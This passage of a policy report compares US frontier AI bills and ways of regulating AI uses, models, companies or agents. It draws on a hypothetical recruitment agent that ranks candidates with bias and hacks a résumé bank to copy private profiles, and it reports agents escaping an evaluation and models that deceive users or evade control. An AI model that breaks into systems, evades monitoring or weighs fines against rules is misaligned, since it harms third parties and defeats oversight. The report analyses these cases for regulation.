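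Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers, the same as the EU AI Act's. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

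Lowering the compute threshold tenfold would help for only about two years if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year. Anthropic now also wants regulators to consider what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of a company's research AI performs. These measures relate more directly to the dangers, but they are harder to define in a statute than a number of operations.

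Enforcement is also a problem. AI companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't tell which models the laws cover. New York City's hiring law had the same weakness, but it should be easier to fix here because a regulator would have to question only a few companies instead of thousands.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law, but its proposals have become much stricter over the past six months. The Great American AI Act could have overridden several state laws on AI developers, including three on frontier developers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted.

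On 23 July, seven weeks after the June draft appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its main provisions as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post). The bill defined a frontier model by the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations, and covered any company that had trained one or started to (*Section-by-Section Summary*, Trahan's office, 2026). Its definition of a frontier developer included no minimum revenue, whereas the June draft had required more than $50 million.

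The July bill's list of dangers would have suited agents quite well. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, includes cyberattacks and theft by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. It excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution wasn't material. This exclusion could lead to disputes, because an agent is always a combination of a model and other software. If a recruitment agent sends a badly worded request and the résumé bank's faulty database deletes a million records, each company could blame the other's program.

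The July bill would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which did not have Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor.

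### Three bills in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals, which now include the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill also uses independent organisations, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

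Something like this already happens informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in 2026 at the government's request, and the Trump administration cleared a broad launch in July. The MONITOR Act would give the practice a legal basis.

The choice between requiring a licence and allowing the government to block a model matters most if the regulator is short of staff. An unexamined model stays off the market if it needs a licence, but under a blocking power it goes on sale unless the government acts in time. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that a failure to act in time is a real possibility, though an understaffed licensing office could also hold up harmless models for months.

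The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, also describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs complains that under current law "the companies write their own rules", which fairly describes SB 53's safety frameworks.

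Testing before internal use is an important addition, because the Hugging Face incident happened before any customer was involved. But OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, so the government's evaluators would also have to check that the test environment could contain the model.

The draft would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to stop a company from fully automating its AI research. But most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after enactment, so even a law passed in January 2027 wouldn't fully apply until mid-2028.

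Some outside checks may start sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar combination in November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

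The wait would give evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model could affect its successor. Whether two or three months is enough depends on how the problem appears. Testers can run thousands of standard questions in a day, but it takes longer to see whether an agent gradually changes as it builds up memories.

Anthropic's lobbying hadn't always matched this. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today.

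Anthropic has since moved towards the November plan voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents, and track how much AI research is done by AI and how well people supervise it. One reason to put this promise into law is that the company can withdraw a voluntary one.

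### Who pays when an agent harms a stranger?

If an agent damages a résumé bank's computers, a fine under SB 53 goes to the state and the bank gets nothing. Of the three federal proposals, Hashim and colleagues single out the SAFE AI draft for making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

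The SAFE AI draft fits agents better than rules about intended purpose do. The bank wouldn't have to show that the developer meant the model to be used for recruitment, since the claim is about an action nobody intended. Liability would also give the developer a reason to prevent harm that no test covered.

But the developer may not be the company at fault. Suppose a vendor gives its recruitment agent an administrator's password when the agent needs only permission to search, and the agent deletes the bank's files. The vendor could have prevented the damage by changing one setting. A workable law would need to divide responsibility, as the discrimination rules in Colorado's act do between developers and deployers.

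It's much less clear that such liability would help a woman the agent never contacted because its search was biased. She would first have to find out that she had been left out, and then convince a court that leaving her out was an action against her.

### Which fairness tools did the drafters keep?

Legislators kept much of the older paperwork but changed what it was about.

| Tool | US fairness-era rules | Frontier laws and bills |
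|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Colorado's 2024 act required one for discrimination | SB 53 requires one for catastrophic risk |
| Documentation | Colorado's developers describe uses, data and limits to deployers | Developers explain their safety measures to the public and the state |
| Outside audit | New York City requires a yearly bias audit | The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills use independent organisations to check developers |
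| Public disclosure | New York City employers post impact ratios | Large developers post safety frameworks |
| Protected groups and slice metrics | Auditors compare results by sex, race and ethnicity | No equivalent in SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
| Individual notice and appeal | Colorado requires an explanation and a chance of human review | No equivalent in SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
| Incident reports | Colorado's 2024 act required deployers to report discrimination they found | California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours |
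| Evaluators inside companies | None | The SAFE AI draft and Amodei's plan |
| Power to block a release | New York City forbids unaudited tools, whatever their results would have been | All three federal bills |

It makes sense that a law about biological weapons doesn't require impact ratios, because they would show no disparity if an attack hurt every group equally. Notice and appeal wouldn't help either, because the people at risk can't appeal against an attack.

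Incident reporting also works better for catastrophes than for discrimination. A company may notice within hours that its agent has broken into a server, but it may need months of hiring records to detect discrimination.

But some of the tools in these laws and bills could help address discrimination. An evaluator working inside an AI company could get data that vendors often kept from New York City's auditors. Before any employer used a closed model, the evaluator could also try the internal edit that Karvonen and Marks used against hiring bias. A standard set of paired CV tests with realistic prompts would add very little to the cost of checking a frontier model.

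The SAFE AI Act's sponsors say it is meant to protect public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, so evaluators might not run those tests unless Congress asked for them. Even then, employers would need to test their own finished agents.

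## Should the law regulate the model, the use or the company?

If employers have to test their finished agents anyway, a legislator might ask why the law should regulate the underlying models at all. Researchers disagree about whether the main duties should fall on uses of AI, on models, on the companies that develop them, or on agents. A fifth proposal would require disclosure and testing along the whole supply chain, without setting a pass mark for fairness.

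Two failures by the vacancy-filling agent help to compare these approaches. In both, the agent does something nobody told it to do. In the first, 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the agent advances 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 0.30 for men and 0.15 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.50. In the second, the agent finds a weakness in a résumé bank's login page while looking for candidates, and copies 50,000 private profiles.

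### Rules about uses

Wang and colleagues think most rules should concern what an AI system does and what happens as a result, whatever technology it contains. They warn that a law that names one technique could push developers towards another, as happened with genetically modified crops. EU law on these crops targets plants that scientists alter with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which the rules didn't cover, although the resulting crops may be just as risky.

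In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a second reason to look beyond the model. A phishing email may simply ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The danger is in the attachment, which the model doesn't receive when it writes the email. A developer could prevent the misuse only by making the model refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where the attack arrives, such as in email scanners.

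They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous abilities. A developer that builds a very good test of a model's hacking ability might discover a danger it can't fix, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to bias, which seems right for the biased ranking. Somebody has to calculate the ratio of 0.50 outside the model, because a model that reads one CV at a time has no record of how many women it has rejected. But some of the remedy can be inside the model, since Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by editing models' internals.

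Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that rules about uses can burden far more people than rules about developers. Under HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helps determine who sees the ad. Better drafting can solve much of this problem, and Colorado's new act already excludes advertising.

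Their other objection is harder to answer. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive people or evade controls, its users usually cannot detect it and may themselves be deceived. A rule that applies only when an employer starts using the model therefore comes too late and puts the duty on the wrong company.

### When the model is the right target

Wang and colleagues would allow technical triggers, such as compute thresholds, if three conditions hold. Rules about uses must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The benefits of the technical rule must outweigh its burdens, including the burden on harmless systems it covers by accident.

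The biased ranking fails the first condition, since an employer can test for it and discrimination law already applies. The break-in is a closer case because compensation wouldn't make the profiles private again, but the theft of 50,000 CVs isn't a catastrophe. An agent that could shut down hospitals across a country would meet the conditions much more easily.

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for model rules by comparing AI models to aircraft. If engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing but still wanted to sell it, governments would regulate its design as well as its use. This argument is strongest for irreversible harm, such as the passengers' deaths, because a rule that only punishes the company afterwards can't undo it.

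Rules for models also apply to fewer companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few developers could carry out the largest training runs, each only once or twice a year. With five such developers, a regulator would have at most ten runs a year to examine. Even if that number has since grown, it is far smaller than the number of employers that use AI in hiring.

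Advocates of rules for models don't necessarily want to drop rules for uses or companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which is about British policy, recommends rules for frontier systems that complement rules for uses. Cullen O'Keefe takes a similar view in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. O'Keefe considers blanket statements unhelpful because some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings.

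Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that rules early in the supply chain suit harms that a regulator can recognise without knowing the context, such as the production of child sexual abuse material, while rules closer to the user suit harms that depend on context. By this test, rules on biased ranking should apply to the employer and the vendor. Hacking is a mixed case, because a security team also needs a model that can find weaknesses in its own computers.

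Even for the most severe risks, Wang and colleagues want regulators to look beyond AI to the whole *risk chain*, the sequence of steps that leads to harm. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs an idea and a genome sequence, then has to turn the sequence into a living pathogen, grow it, test it and spread it. Governments can control materials and laboratories as well as models. Regulators would list the obstacles at each step, identify which existing rules depend on them, and check whether AI removes any of those obstacles.

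The résumé bank may have survived with a weak login page because few skilled hackers had time to attack it, and cheap agents remove that obstacle. New York's hiring law protects only people who have applied. That gap mattered less when recruiters had to search résumé banks by hand. Legislators could require better security from résumé banks and extend the hiring law to outreach without mentioning language models in either rule.

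The main practical objection to model rules is that somebody has to decide which models they cover. Compute is a poor guide to ability, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it is also hard to define. For example, some developers use one model to generate training data for another. Suppose a model takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and generating its synthetic data took another 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model crosses the 10²⁶ threshold only if the compute used to generate the data counts.

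The Center for Data Innovation wants the US government's AI testing centre to define frontier models by the capabilities that make them risky. Capabilities are the right thing to measure, but a rule that applies only after a model has shown a dangerous ability gives developers a reason not to test for one. A regulator could make the tests compulsory, but it would first have to decide which developers must run them.

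### Rules about companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use developers' spending to decide which companies the law covers. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The dollar figure is only an illustration. Once the law covers a company, it can address everything risky the company does, including its work on models below any compute threshold.

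One argument for regulating the company is based on a comparison between drug companies and banks. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because its maker changes something at head office. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so US law often regulates the bank as a whole. An AI developer resembles a bank because it keeps updating and running its models after release.

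Regulating the company has two clear advantages when the system is an agent. It covers internal use, such as a developer running an unreleased agent to make money on financial markets. It also avoids arguments about whether an update creates a new model. The company could report at regular intervals, and whenever it made a decision likely to add major capabilities or a risk of severe harm, whether that decision was to retrain a model or to connect an old one to new tools.

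A developer that spends $1.2 billion could try to avoid a spending threshold by creating two subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

The spending test has a more serious weakness. A start-up that spends $200 million could build an agent good enough at hacking to break into the résumé bank, and the law wouldn't cover it. The paper says that rules for the largest companies may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread, but that they would still be necessary. It admits to having no "very good answer" for the companies behind the frontier.

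They also leave open what the law should require, which could range from public disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants get. The advocacy group ARI argues that disclosure isn't enough. It says that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and that no outside standard stopped them. An essay in Lawfare describes one option, an industry body whose rules bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body. The essay responds that its governance and its relationship with the supervisor should be designed carefully, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee much.

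Ball has also warned, in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, that an agency created to police dangerous models could gradually start regulating how people use AI. An agency that supervises companies could do the same. People worried about biased hiring might welcome that, because Ball and Ramakrishnan designed this kind of regime for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it would otherwise do little about hiring.

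### Disclosure and testing without a fairness score

Raman and colleagues concentrate on fairness. They don't think the law can require one outcome from a general-purpose model, such as a selection rate for each group that is at least 80% of the highest group's, because what counts as fair depends on the use. Removing bias from the model itself can also make it less useful. For example, a model that avoids all racist language may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes.

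Under this proposal, model providers and deployers would divide the work. Model providers would study how their training decisions affect fairness later, including which biases remain after fine-tuning. They would also disclose which organisations use their models and in what fields. Deployers would disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the system personalises its answers, and what people use it for. Both could give some of this information only to auditors and regulators.

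Deployers would also test the system before and after release, using real and synthetic data. Outside evaluators would do some of the testing because a company's own staff, though they have better access, may have reasons to overlook a problem.

In the hiring case, an evaluator would find the ratio of 0.50 at one employer. If the provider had disclosed that 300 employers use the same model for hiring, researchers could then check the other 299 for the same problem.

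Raman and colleagues would decide which systems need the most scrutiny by considering how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how widely companies use it, and which groups bear the harm. A small program that allocates transplant organs could therefore face stricter rules than a huge model that writes advertisements.

But publishing a ratio of 0.50 doesn't in itself get more women interviews, and New York's experience suggests that publicity alone has little effect. Raman and colleagues accept that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability. Their better reply is that information makes other remedies possible, since a regulator or a rejected applicant needs evidence before bringing a discrimination claim.

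A test can also miss the problem because it takes the system's goal for granted. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe a US program that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with comparable illnesses, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. With a closer measure of need, the proportion of Black patients selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

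They would have auditors ask who chose the goal, who controls the system, who benefits from it or suffers from its errors, and who can challenge a decision. An auditor of the recruitment agent would then ask why the employer wanted people without career gaps. These questions fit well with the duties Raman and colleagues propose, but they would make each audit slower and more contentious.

### Rules for the agent itself

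Faroldi wants the law to treat sufficiently general agents less like products and more like people who have to follow rules. Lawmakers tell people what they mustn't do and expect them to understand, without assigning each person an intended purpose and listing the ways they might depart from it. Faroldi thinks this approach could work for an agent that responds to reasons, behaves too unpredictably to be controlled by physical restraints alone, and has internal states that outsiders can't fully inspect.

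A developer would have to train the agent to treat a law as a reason to act, rather than as a cost. Suppose the résumé bank's private profiles are worth $100,000 to the employer and the expected fine for stealing them is $20,000. An agent that only weighs costs would break in, while one that treats the ban as a reason not to steal would look for candidates elsewhere.

It is hard to check which kind of agent a company has built. Both kinds might behave perfectly in a test, and Faroldi accepts that observers can't reliably tell real acceptance of a rule from mere compliance. Courts have the same problem with people, but they can fine or imprison them. An agent has no money of its own, and prison would have no effect on it. If the law held only the agent responsible, its developer could avoid paying.

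Faroldi anticipates some of this and proposes a study of mandatory insurance and *developer backstop liability*, under which the developer could have to pay if nobody else did. In the shorter term, Faroldi wants the EU to test whether its risk-management rules work for agents already on sale, and to create a separate risk assessment method for them. The EU's code of practice would also require or encourage tests of long sequences of actions, because each step in a harmful sequence can look harmless on its own.

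*Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) would also start with the kind of system being regulated. It criticizes the AI Act for putting a robot that comforts a grieving child in the same "limited risk" tier as a program that recommends videos. The distinction makes sense, but it doesn't help much with the two cases here, because the same agent caused both harms and its category can't determine how the law should respond to each.

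Milder rules for agents seem more useful at present. A government could require each agent to carry an identifier traceable to a responsible company, keep logs, and get approval before certain actions. The résumé bank could then refuse requests from unidentified agents and know which company to contact about the others. An agent that stole a password might still pass as a human user, so its vendor would also need to limit which sites it could reach, using software the agent couldn't change.

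### Which approach catches which harm?

| Approach | Biased ranking | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Makes the employer or vendor test the hiring process | Can make someone pay afterwards, but a hiring rule wouldn't prevent it |
| Models | Can find bias in standard tests, but misses bias from the vendor's instructions | Can find hacking ability before release, but misses a vendor's careless settings |
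| Companies | Misses it unless the law adds discrimination to the list of risks | Covers large developers and their internal agents, but misses small ones |
| Disclosure and testing | Reveals the pattern, but another law has to supply the remedy | Helps investigators trace the model and warn its other users |
| Agents | Logs show whom the agent passed over | Limits on access can stop it, and an identifier shows whom to contact |

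No single approach handles both cases well. For biased ranking, a hiring rule works best when combined with duties to disclose and test, because those duties produce the evidence needed to get a remedy under the hiring rule. For the break-in, the vendor should limit what the agent can reach, and the developer should test for hacking and keep its own agents contained. A rule that covers only the largest developers would not require all of these steps.

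Curl and Rozenshtein suggest starting with the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In the break-in, that is probably the vendor, which could have restricted the agent to the résumé bank's normal search page. In the ranking case, it is usually the employer or the vendor, since they can test the finished process. But if the bias comes from a closed model, only the developer can fix it directly. Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge that people will often disagree about who the least-cost avoider is.

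### How everyone can escape responsibility

Some combinations of these rules would leave gaps, even if each rule is sensible. A country might have strict rules for AI in hiring and a separate law for developers that spend over $1 billion a year. Suppose a manager there asks an office agent for a cheap flight, and it breaks into an airline's booking system. The hiring rules don't cover travel, and the second law doesn't cover the vendor, which is a small firm, or the model's developer, which spends $300 million. Neither law gives anyone a duty to prevent the break-in, and hacking offences usually require intent, which nobody had.

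A law that requires disclosure but no corrective action leaves a different gap, because everyone involved can comply while the agent keeps rejecting women. The employer can report the ratio of 0.50 and blame the vendor's software, the vendor can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the vendor's instructions.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that nobody in the supply chain understands the whole system. The developer understands the model's limits but not how customers will use it, and the user who knows the job doesn't know the model's weaknesses. Some risks appear only when the parts work together.

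One solution is to hold the organisation that uses a system responsible for the result, whatever caused it. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for its results.

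If the law holds the user liable, victims know whom to sue, but the user may be a small firm that couldn't have found the fault. Liability can also give companies a reason not to monitor their agents closely, as Reed and colleagues warn, because monitoring creates evidence against them. A legislator could reduce that incentive by making logs compulsory and letting courts draw conclusions from missing ones.

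*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes, as a useful minimum, that some identifiable company must hold each duty, wherever the law draws the line between a model and a system. Compensation could follow product liability law. Wang and colleagues explain that under that law an injured person can hold every company in the chain of sale liable, and the court leaves the companies to sort out who ultimately pays.

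Suppose the break-in costs the résumé bank $2 million, and a court assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor, 20% to the developer and 10% to the employer. If each is liable for the whole amount, the bank can collect all $2 million from the developer, even if the vendor is bankrupt. The developer might invoke the usual exception for component makers, under which a company that supplies a sound part generally isn't liable for the finished product. But once a vendor has fine-tuned a model, it is hard to separate the part from the finished product. Requiring vendors to carry insurance would make the developer less likely to have to pay the vendor's share.

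Liability would help the women in the ranking case less. Curl and Rozenshtein note that lawsuits tend to undercompensate groups whose members each lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A rejected applicant has lost a chance of an interview, which is hard to value and may be worth less than the cost of suing. A regulator with access to the employer's test results could bring one case for all the women.
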